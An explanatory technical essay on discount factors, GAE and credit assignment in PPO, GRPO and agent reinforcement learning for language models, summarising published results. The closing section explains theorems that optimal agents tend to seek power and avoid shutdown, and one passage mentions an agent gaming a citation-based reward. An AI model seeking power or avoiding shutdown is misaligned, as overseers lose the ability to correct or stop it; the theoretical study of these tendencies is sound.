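PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, that is, if the expected return after taking it is higher than the average for that state. PPO implementations normally estimate the advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

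GAE starts from the error that temporal-difference learning corrects in its value estimates V:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose γ = 1 and the value function estimates a language model's chance of answering correctly. If one token raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, its δ is 0.3, even though the reward comes much later.

A single δ relies entirely on V. Adding up k consecutive errors, discounted by γ, cancels the value estimates in between and leaves k observed rewards and one later estimate:

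rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

With a large k, the result depends mostly on observed rewards, which are noisy. With a small k, it depends mostly on V, which may be wrong. GAE averages the results for all k, using the weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. The error from j steps later appears in every sum with k greater than j, and the weights of those sums add up to λʲ. The average is therefore

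Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The weights form a geometric series, as the discount weights do, so they add up to 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 17 steps, compared with an effective horizon of 100. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, it is 20 tokens, even though the objective doesn't discount. Like the effective horizon, this number only gives a scale, and actions further back still receive some credit.

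At λ = 0, later rewards affect the advantage only through the next value estimate. At λ = 1, the advantage is the observed return minus V(sₜ), because all other value estimates cancel. If γ is also 1, as in AsyncWebRL, the final reward counts in full toward the advantage of every earlier action.

### How a value function carries credit further

The earlier choice between 1 point now and 10 points in 100 steps shows how γ and λ differ. Suppose the agent currently picks each option half the time.

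| γ | λ | Value estimates | Advantage of taking 1 now | Advantage of waiting | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | exact | −4.5 | +4.5 | waiting |
| 1 | 0.95 | always 0 | +1 | +0.06 | taking 1 now |
| 1 | 1 | always 0 | +1 | +10 | waiting |
| 0.95 | 1 | exact | +0.47 | −0.47 | taking 1 now |

With γ = 1 and exact values, the value estimate rises from 5.5 to 10 as soon as the agent chooses to wait. The decision gets its credit immediately, so it doesn't matter that λ = 0.95 gives almost no weight to errors 100 steps later. If the value estimates are always 0, the only nonzero error on the waiting path comes with the reward, and its weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Training then moves towards the worse option. Raising λ to 1 fixes this even if the value estimates stay at 0.

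With γ = 0.95, taking 1 point now is optimal, and better value estimates don't change that. A short credit-assignment horizon, by contrast, makes long-range behaviour harder to learn but doesn't make the objective short-sighted. Schulman and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of bias relative to the undiscounted objective. Setting γ below 1 biases the policy update however accurate the value function is, whereas setting λ below 1 does so only if the value function is inaccurate.

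"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports that a simulated two-legged robot learned a fast and stable gait in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The best settings were γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. These values of γ give effective horizons of 1 to 2 seconds, but 1/(1 − γλ) is only 0.2 to 0.7 seconds.

The value function, or critic, must first learn to predict late rewards. Many programs also use λ = 0.95 to calculate the critic's training targets. The target for an early step then depends little on the final reward directly and mostly on the critic's own later estimates. Over many updates, both information about the reward and errors in the critic's estimates can spread back to earlier steps this way.

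### PPO on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues found that these errors can ruin training on long answers. They trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tested the model on recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

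Standard PPO failed almost immediately, with responses becoming much shorter and less accurate. Yuan and colleagues trace this to two common practices that cause separate problems.

Some training setups start the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. Used as a critic, it produces estimates that rise as the response gets longer, even if the answer is no more likely to be correct. Each rise adds a positive error δ. A token's estimated advantage accumulates the errors from that token onward, so the estimates were too high, most of all for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse in length to this bias, because it taught the model to favour tokens near the start.

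Their remedy is value pretraining. Before changing the language model, they have it write responses and train the critic to predict the actual final rewards, with λ = 1. After this, responses no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the critic overfits if pretraining goes on too long.

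The other practice is to use λ = 0.95 for both the critic and the policy. This default comes from Atari and MuJoCo, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and returns are noisy. In a reasoning task, the only reward comes at the end, and its direct contribution shrinks by a factor of λ for each token back from the end. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, about 5 × 10⁻²³ of it remains. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and keep a lower λ for the policy, since noise does less harm when fitting a critic than when updating a policy. They call PPO with both changes VC-PPO.

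The table gives the share of AIME problems solved on the first attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | 1/(1 − λ) in tokens | λ for the critic | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | no limit | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | none | whole response | no critic | 35.8% |

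The best policy setting has a scale of only 100 tokens, although responses can be thousands of tokens long. This is good evidence that a trained critic can pass credit back over the remaining tokens. Yuan and colleagues report an improvement from 5.6% to 49.0%, but part of it comes from doubling the token limit to 16,000. With the limit kept at 8,000, the result is 41.9%.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from fixing the decay. Yuan and colleagues report 29.4% for VC-PPO without separate λ values, the same score as with both λ values set to 1, and the two results probably come from the same run. If so, the comparison shows that λ = 1 makes policy updates too noisy, but it doesn't show how much λ = 0.95 harms a pretrained critic.

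### Matching λ to the length of the response

The same group tested more of these choices a month later in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). A fixed λ gives the same scale of 20 tokens whether a response has 100 tokens or 10,000. They instead make the scale proportional to the length L of the response:

1/(1 − λ) = 0.05 × L, so λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × L)

The scale is 50 tokens for a 1,000-token response (λ = 0.98) and 500 tokens for a 10,000-token response (λ = 0.998). The critic still uses λ = 1.

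With this and several other changes, the AIME score rose from 5% for standard PPO to 60%. It fell to 45% with a fixed λ, to 33% without separate λ values for the policy and critic, and to 11% without value pretraining. The paper attributes the drop to 33% to the decay of the reward signal. The larger drop without pretraining suggests that a badly initialized critic hurts performance more than a short credit-assignment horizon does.

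Even the adaptive rule gives the first token almost no direct credit. For any long response, λᴸ is close to e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so nearly all the useful signal at that token has to come from the critic.

Other groups have set λ to 1 for the policy as well, with mixed results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on the MATH problems at λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes two projects that used PPO with γ = 1 and λ = 1. Training was stable in one, and the other got better results than with GRPO, though only on logic puzzles. However, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training was unstable at λ = 1 and stable at lower values. Those runs used only four to eight problems each, so they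 are weak evidence about training on large datasets.

### The same credit for every token

GRPO has no critic, so it avoids both the decay and the problem of a badly initialized critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it largely to save computing resources, since a critic is usually about as large as the language model. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes it especially hard for a critic to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

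Suppose a model writes four responses to a problem and only one is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in the correct response gets +1.73, whether it is the first or the ten-thousandth.

Every token in the response therefore gets the same credit, regardless of how much it contributed to the reward. If a correct response contains an error that the model later fixed, training makes both the error and the correction more likely. The problem grows in longer tasks. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, takes dozens of correct actions, and then fails. The correct actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

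Uniform credit can still work because these errors tend to cancel over many responses. In the example with four responses, a harmless phrase that appears in all of them gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to about zero. A useful step occurs more often in right answers, so its probability rises on average. The updates are noisy, however, and the program can reduce this noise only by sampling more responses.

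*VinePPO* (2024) assigns credit more precisely without training a critic. It has the language model finish the same partial response several times and averages the rewards to estimate that partial response's value. If six of nine continuations started before a reasoning step succeed, and three of nine started after it succeed, the step gets an advantage of −0.33. This method avoids a critic's systematic errors but requires generating many extra responses.

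Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) use a method that needs less computation in *GRPO-λ*, which adds λ-based weights to GRPO. Its average score on five maths benchmarks was more than 3 points higher than GRPO's. However, all tokens in a response still start with the same advantage, so the weights depend only on a token's position and can't identify which step determined the outcome.

### The cost of longer tasks

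In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study of more than 1,200 training runs, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra data uniform credit requires. In their control tasks, the agent received a single reward at the end of each episode. They varied the episode length and the batch size (the number of episodes per update).

In Pendulum, where an agent swings up and balances a pole, GRPO outperformed a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic at every batch size when episodes lasted 5 steps. With 25 steps, GRPO needed batches of at least 256 episodes to do better, and with 200 steps it needed 65,536. Larger batches favoured GRPO because they average out noise but can't correct a critic's systematic errors. GRPO often only matched versions of PPO with a higher λ.

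Direct measurements of the noise fit this explanation. For GRPO in Pendulum, the batch size at which signal and noise are equally strong rose from 13 to 533 episodes as the length increased from 5 to 200 steps. In HalfCheetah, a running task, it rose from 144 to 4,032.

The pattern was similar for language models doing command-line tasks with up to 64 turns and one reward at the end. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048. One version of PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 and used about a quarter of the computing time. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

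The objective was the same for PPO and GRPO throughout these comparisons, but training needed different numbers of episodes to connect early actions with a late reward. An engineer can therefore shorten the credit-assignment horizon to speed up learning without lowering the value of late rewards. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, setting γ to 1 and λ to 0.80 per turn, which gives a scale of five turns. Scores on their search tasks were lower with λ at 0.60 or 0.85, although they too ran each setting only once.

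## Language-model agents trained on the outcome of long tasks

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns. In each turn, the model reads what has happened so far, writes reasoning and makes a tool call, such as a web search or a shell command. The environment then returns the result. The episode ends when the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a limit. A program then checks the outcome and gives a single reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

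Zhang gives typical episode lengths of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens for these agents. In one setup using SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off two other alarms. Automatic tests check all three changes. If the agent leaves one of those two on, it gets a reward of 0, the same as an agent that only reads the list of alarms and declares the task done.

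The environment responds to the agent's actions during the episode, unlike in single-response training. If an agent deletes a file in turn 3, the file is still missing in turn 60, and the final check may fail because of it. How much such late consequences affect training depends on γ and on what counts as a step.

### One action or many

Engineers can treat the whole interaction as one action. The training program joins all the turns into one long sequence, leaves the tool results out of the update because the model didn't write them, and gives the sequence one score. Formally this is a contextual bandit again, so GRPO works as it does for single responses. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), who present a library of training environments in *GEM*, point out that this effectively fixes γ at 1, so a search in the first turn gets full credit for a success 60 turns later.

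This kind of training accounts for the later effects of an agent's choices within an episode, even though a bandit has only one step. The single "action" includes everything the agent does in the episode, and the score depends on how the environment responded along the way.

Liu and colleagues name two drawbacks of this approach. It gives the agent no incentive to finish quickly, and it can't use separate rewards for separate turns. An engineer could restore the incentive by multiplying the final score by a factor that shrinks as the number of turns grows, much as Ayoub and colleagues did with reasoning tokens.

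The alternative is to treat each turn as an action. If the only reward is R at the end of turn T, the return from turn t is

Gₜ = γᵀ⁻ᵗ R

In a successful 20-turn episode with γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the first turn has a return of 0.38 and the last a return of 1. The program used by Liu and colleagues calculates this return for every turn, subtracts the average over all turns in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a turn gets the resulting advantage, so discounting applies between turns but not within them.

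### Published settings

Several research groups use γ = 0.95 per turn, following the GiGPO method in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The GiGPO agents trained on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 turns and exceed 20,000 tokens. The effective horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 turns, and a reward in turn 50 has a weight of 0.08 in the return from turn 1.

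GiGPO samples eight attempts at the same task and adds two advantages. The first compares the undiscounted total rewards of the attempts, as GRPO does. The second compares the discounted returns of actions that the agent took in the same state. The discount factor therefore affects only the second advantage. If no state occurs twice, that advantage is zero and GiGPO is the same as GRPO.

In an example from WebShop, the discount distinguishes the right action from a mistake that the agent later corrects. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item on a results page, finds that it is the wrong one, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another attempt, it moves on to the next page of results and fails. With γ below 1, opening the first item has the highest return, opening the second has a slightly lower return because success came later, and moving on has a return of 0. With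 γ = 1, opening either item would have the same return.

GiGPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.1%. This result supports comparing actions taken in the same state, but not the specific discount factor of 0.95, which Ma and colleagues note GiGPO adopted without testing alternatives. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) and *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) use the same value. *GAGPO* (2026) combines it with λ = 0.8, so 1/(1 − γλ) is only about four turns. *PGPO* (2026) discounts returns by 0.95 but uses a factor of 1 when it measures progress between turns.

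*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) uses a much lower γ of 0.4 per turn. Its 32-billion-parameter model writes CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics chips, and revises each one over four turns. Each version scores 0 if the kernel is wrong and otherwise 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. If three successive versions score 0, 0.8 and 1.8, the failed first version still gets some credit for leading to the better ones, with a return of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.8, or about 0.61.

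They compared this setting with γ = 0.8, and also tried using the highest discounted score instead of the sum. The sum with γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, while the highest discounted score with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. Each training attempt has a fixed number of turns, so a low γ can't encourage the model to stop early.

A low γ per turn can still give a long horizon in tokens. If each turn uses the full 16,384 tokens that Kevin's training initially allowed, a γ of 0.4 per turn equals about 0.99994 per token, an effective horizon of about 17,900 tokens. An ALFWorld turn has about 400 tokens, so a γ of 0.95 per turn gives an effective horizon of about 7,800 tokens. Measured in turns, Kevin's horizon is much shorter than ALFWorld's, at 1.7 turns compared with 20.

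Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a search agent that averages 23 steps per task. In correct attempts, step i of T receives the final reward multiplied by γᵀ⁻ⁱ, so early steps receive more when the attempt is short. Moonshot AI gives no value for γ. In a correct 23-step attempt, the first step would receive 80% of the reward at γ = 0.99 but only 32% at γ = 0.95.

ProCredit uses γ = 1. Ma and colleagues argue that the returns are still finite because the number of turns is limited and the rewards are bounded.

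| System | Step | γ | Turns per episode | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO on ALFWorld | turn | 0.95, in part of the signal | up to 50 | can exceed 20,000 per episode | Feng and colleagues; *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* |
| GAGPO on ALFWorld and WebShop | turn | 0.95 | up to 50 and 15 | same limits as GiGPO | *GAGPO* |
| PGPO on ALFWorld | turn | 0.95 for returns, 1 for progress | up to 50 | not given | *PGPO* |
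| Kevin | turn | 0.4 | 4 | up to 16,384 per turn, later about 22,000 | Baronio and colleagues |
| Kimi-Researcher | turn | below 1, value not published | 23 on average | not given | Moonshot AI |
| GEM, games and question answering | turn | 0.9 | depends on the task | up to 4,096 per turn | Liu and colleagues |
| GEM, other tasks | turn | 1 | depends on the task | up to 4,096 per turn | Liu and colleagues |
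| ProCredit on AppWorld | turn | 1 | up to 50 | up to 28,672–32,768 per episode | Ma and colleagues |

Most of these settings come from experiments on open models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, and none comes from a flagship model of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They are therefore evidence of what researchers use, not of how the leading laboratories train their most capable agents.

### What ends or extends an episode

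Without discounting, a turn limit is often an agent's only incentive to finish quickly, because a strategy that needs 51 turns earns no reward if the limit is 50. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers who use GRPO tune the turn limit to make agents more efficient. The limits in standard test environments have remained low. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses 50 turns for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop.

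A token limit can end the episode sooner. Ma and colleagues allow 50 turns of up to 2,048 tokens each, but their smallest configuration limits the whole interaction to 28,672 tokens after the prompt. An agent that used all 2,048 tokens in every turn would run out after 14 turns. A limit on running time can also end the episode early, but slow tools use up that limit too.

When an agent in AppWorld reaches the turn limit, the program checks the result as it stands. It doesn't add an estimate of what the agent could have achieved with more turns, whereas the bootstrapping robot controllers of Pardo and colleagues did. The horizon therefore ends at the limit, even at γ = 1.

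A model can be used with more turns than it had in training. Kevin was trained on four turns per task, but Baronio and colleagues tested it with eight. It gained more from the extra turns than a version trained on single attempts. Its best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 0.85 times for the single-attempt version.

Long episodes also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The episode can continue if the model replaces its history with a summary whenever the context gets too long. Moonshot AI reports that a search agent can run out of space within 10 iterations without context management, which lets a single attempt run for more than 50.

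The reward horizon can span a whole attempt even when the model summarizes its work along the way. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) describes training in which summaries divide an attempt into segments, each starting from the question and the latest summary. The program calculates one advantage from the final answer and applies it to the tokens in all segments, including the summaries. Training can therefore reward the model for writing a summary that helps it succeed much later. That incentive would disappear if each segment were a separate episode with its own reward.

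One study compared several methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents. SUPO, ECHO and Self-Credit shorten the context during an attempt, while GRPO and GiGPO don't.

| Method | What the agent keeps when the context is full | Turns, 32B model | Accuracy, 32B model | Turns, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no mechanism | 13.2 | 33.3% | 10.8 | 27.7% |
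| GiGPO | no mechanism | 10.9 | 38.2% | 6.7 | 26.1% |
| SUPO | a summary | 40.8 | 36.9% | 13.4 | 32.1% |
| ECHO | selected earlier turns | 45.8 | 41.4% | 62.6 | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | a summary that cites earlier turns | 39.4 | 47.0% | 37.9 | 40.6% |

Longer episodes did not always produce better answers. With the 8B model, ECHO took almost five times as many turns as SUPO and was equally accurate. SUPO is the clearest test of summarizing because it assigns credit uniformly, as GRPO does. With the 32B model, it tripled the number of turns, but its accuracy gain of 3.6 points is smaller than the variation between its training runs.

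How much of an episode an agent can see does not determine which rewards count in its training. In the ALFWorld setup of *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, the model sees only the two most recent steps, although an episode can last 50. The final reward still affects training on earlier turns, including those the model can no longer see.

### A guessing game where discounting helps

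Liu and colleagues tested the effect of γ in a game where an agent guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which guesses the middle of the remaining range each time. Liu and colleagues give the optimal number of turns as log₂ 50, or about 5.6. Binary search needs at most six guesses, and slightly fewer than five on average if a correct guess ends the game.

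Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different discount factors. Lower values led to fewer turns, and the average number of turns approached the optimum. In an example number-guessing game with γ = 0.9, the agent guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which narrowed the range to the correct answer, 22. With γ = 0.999, the agent used all ten guesses without finding the number, and its tenth guess repeated an earlier one.

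At γ = 0.9, success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the start of the game and success on the tenth is worth 0.39, which gives the agent an incentive to finish sooner. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.995 and 0.991, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer the faster strategy.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failed game at γ = 0.999 to this weak incentive, but the objective can't fully explain it. An agent that runs out of guesses misses the reward for a correct answer, so even an undiscounted agent should prefer a strategy that always succeeds within six guesses. Discounting probably also made binary search easier to learn, because it distinguished good guesses from wasted ones even in games the agent won.

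Discounting suits this game especially well because the fastest strategy is also the most reliable. A repeated guess provides no information, so an agent that learns to avoid repeating guesses saves time without losing accuracy.

### AppWorld, where discounting loses hard tasks

Discounting had the opposite effect on success in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents carry out everyday requests. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others, with three training runs for each setting.

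The ProCredit method reruns the task's tests after every turn. The reward for the turn is half the change in the share of tests passed, and success at the end adds 1 point. In the alarm example, correcting one of the three alarms earns 0.167 points. The training signal again has two parts. The first compares the total scores of different attempts without discounting. The second takes the return from each turn and subtracts the average return over all turns in all attempts at that task. The experiment changed γ only in the second part.

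The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed. GiGPO used the same progress rewards as ProCredit here, while GRPO used only the final outcome.

| Model | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9B | 72.8 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35B | 75.0 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

Removing the discount raised ProCredit's completion rate by 3 points for the smallest model and by 10 and 13.5 points for the two larger ones. The 3-point gain is weak evidence because it is close to the variation between training runs. The evidence is stronger for the larger models because GiGPO also improved substantially at those sizes without discounting. With γ = 0.95, both methods did worse than plain GRPO at the two larger sizes, despite having more detailed rewards.

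Ma and colleagues explain the result with what they call a length tax. At γ = 0.95, each additional turn reduces the value of all later rewards by 5%, whether the agent wastes the turn or uses it to read necessary information.

The discount's penalty on longer attempts matters most when every attempt at a task succeeds. All attempts then have the same total score, so comparing those scores gives no signal, and only the turn-level part of the credit remains. In such groups, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time with γ = 0.95. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened only 5% to 16% of the time.

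Agents trained with discounting took fewer turns and generally succeeded less often. Ma and colleagues grouped the test tasks by how often GRPO solved them.

| Model | Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B | medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B | hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
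| 9B | easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B | hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Discounting shortened easy tasks by about three turns for the 4B model, with almost no drop in success. For the 9B model, success fell even on easy tasks and fell by about half on hard ones.

### Telling waste from needed steps

As with longer answers to a single prompt, n more turns are worthwhile under discounting only if they multiply the chance of success by more than 1/γⁿ. At γ = 0.95, one more turn has to raise that chance by about 5% of its current value, five turns by 29% and ten turns by 67%. If an agent could raise its chance of success from 90% to 93%, a relative increase of about 3%, by using one turn to check its work, it should skip the check at γ = 0.95 but make it at γ = 0.98, where the required increase is only about 2%.

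Discounting is therefore useful when agents waste turns on actions that have little effect on success, as in the guessing game. It does harm when each extra turn slightly improves the chance of success, as checking results and reading documentation typically do. A discount per turn may also encourage an agent to do more in each turn, for example by writing one script instead of making five calls, because nothing within a turn is discounted.

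This trade-off doesn't fully explain the losses in AppWorld. For the 9B model on hard tasks, the undiscounted agent took about 7 more turns and succeeded twice as often. At γ = 0.95, seven more turns are worth taking if they raise the success rate by at least about 43%, so the undiscounted agent was probably better even by the discounted objective. This calculation is rough because it uses average turn counts that include failed attempts and ignores the progress rewards.

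In another experiment, Ma and colleagues applied the discount only in groups where every attempt succeeded, so that it would shorten solutions to tasks the agent could already do. The 9B model's success on hard tasks still fell from 19.4% to 15.4%, although the 4B model's hardly changed. Hard tasks rarely produce groups in which every attempt succeeds, so the likely cause is that the larger model learned to finish quickly on easier tasks and carried that habit over to tasks that needed more turns.

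### Credit for individual turns

Agents can also learn which turns mattered without discounting. GiGPO does this by comparing actions taken in the same state, and later methods extend the idea. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links states from different attempts in a graph and passes credit along it. It reports improvements over GRPO of up to 22% on WebShop and 14% on ALFWorld. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GiGPO's two kinds of advantage but weights the turn-level advantage more heavily when the model's response was more surprising than usual for that attempt. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed weighting.

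These comparisons require different attempts to reach the same states. A program that can test partial results removes that requirement. With the 4B model, ProCredit completed 71.5% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 65.4% for a version that kept each attempt's total score but did not credit turns separately. The gain therefore comes from the timing of the progress rewards.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the language model to measure an agent's progress on search questions. It calculates the probability that the copy assigns to the correct answer before and after each tool call. A search that finds useful evidence raises this probability and earns credit, even if the agent later gives a wrong answer. Training with TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2% to 35.6%, but this comparison is with the model before that training,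 not with another training method.

In Yin and colleagues' method, Self-Credit, the agent itself identifies the useful turns by citing them in its summaries. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the program compares citations across attempts. It gives extra credit to turns that only successful attempts cite and a larger penalty to those that only failed attempts cite. Without this comparison, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 28.9%.

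A learned value function can also be used to assign credit to individual actions. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict the final result from intermediate states, with γ = 1. The change in its prediction determines each action's credit, and the credits in an attempt add up exactly to the attempt's total advantage. Compared with the method it builds on, the full method improved success by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. It also needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment, because it restarts attempts from intermediate states to observe their outcomes.

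## What the power-seeking theorems assume about the discount factor

Published discount factors for language-model agents range from 0.4 to 1 per turn, and the theorems about power-seeking don't all cover that range. Turner and colleagues proved some of their results for every γ from 0 to 1, but those results require an exact symmetry that few environments have. Their claim that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown applies to many more environments, but they proved it only for agents that maximize average reward over an endless future.

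Turner and colleagues study environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. They keep the environment constant, vary the reward function, and work out which actions are optimal most often.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and handcuffs take it away. Their formal measure, POWER, averages the optimal value of a state over many reward functions:

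POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The remaining discount weights, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the sum into a reward per step. Without this factor, the values would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

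Suppose each state gives an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its current state, its POWER is 1/2, the average reward. If it can either stay or move to a second state and remain there, it picks the better of two rewards, so POWER is 2/3. γ doesn't affect POWER in either case, but it does if the agent must return immediately from the second state. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 at γ = 0 to 0.58 as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0, only the next step counts, and the agent has two choices there. A higher γ gives more weight to the forced return.

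One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The optimal action does not always seek the most POWER. In a counterexample by Turner and colleagues at γ = 1, one action leads to a state with access to three final states (POWER 0.75), and another leads to a state with access to two of those three (POWER 0.67). The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour when the best final state is one of the two that both actions can reach.

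POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. By this measure, someone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some ticket they could choose wins. To address this, Turner and colleagues also define a version that uses only the policies an agent knows how to find.

### Counting reward functions

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a way of counting. Turner and colleagues start from any one reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action.

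Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting argument with a simplified Pac-Man game. The player either dies immediately or survives and gets a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest reward in two of them and a fruit has it in the other four, so survival is optimal for most permutations. The result is the same for any three different numbers.

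Turner and colleagues' definition requires only that, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour the action as favour the alternative, so a tie is enough. It also counts every permutation equally, although they acknowledge that designers may be more likely to choose some reward functions than others.

### Results for every discount factor

Two of the results, Proposition 6.6 on states and Proposition 6.9 on actions, hold for every γ. Both apply when one set of options contains an exact copy of another. Suppose going left leads to a small region, and going right leads to a region with the same layout and one extra path. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes right better. This swap matches each reward function that makes left better with its own counterpart that makes right better, so right is better under at least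 as many reward functions as left.

This works at any γ because the two regions match step by step, so discounting affects both equally. The condition is hard to meet because if the options on the right start even one step later, they get less weight and the copy is no longer exact. Proposition 6.9 also requires that the agent can't reach either region by some other action.

Shutdown can meet these conditions when one action shuts the agent down immediately and another leads immediately to a state where the agent can remain. Because both outcomes occur at the same time, swapping their rewards reverses the choice at any γ above 0. Shutdown then can't be optimal for more permutations of the rewards than the alternative, even at γ = 0.1. This argument fails if the agent needs a hundred steps to reach a state where it can remain.

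### Average reward and shutdown

At γ = 1, the total reward over an endless future can be infinite, so Turner and colleagues use the average reward per step in the long run. Rewards during any finite stretch of steps don't affect this average, so an optimal agent would go without reward for a million steps to reach a final state that gives slightly more reward per step than the alternatives. In language-model training at γ = 1, the objective is instead the total reward within one finite episode.

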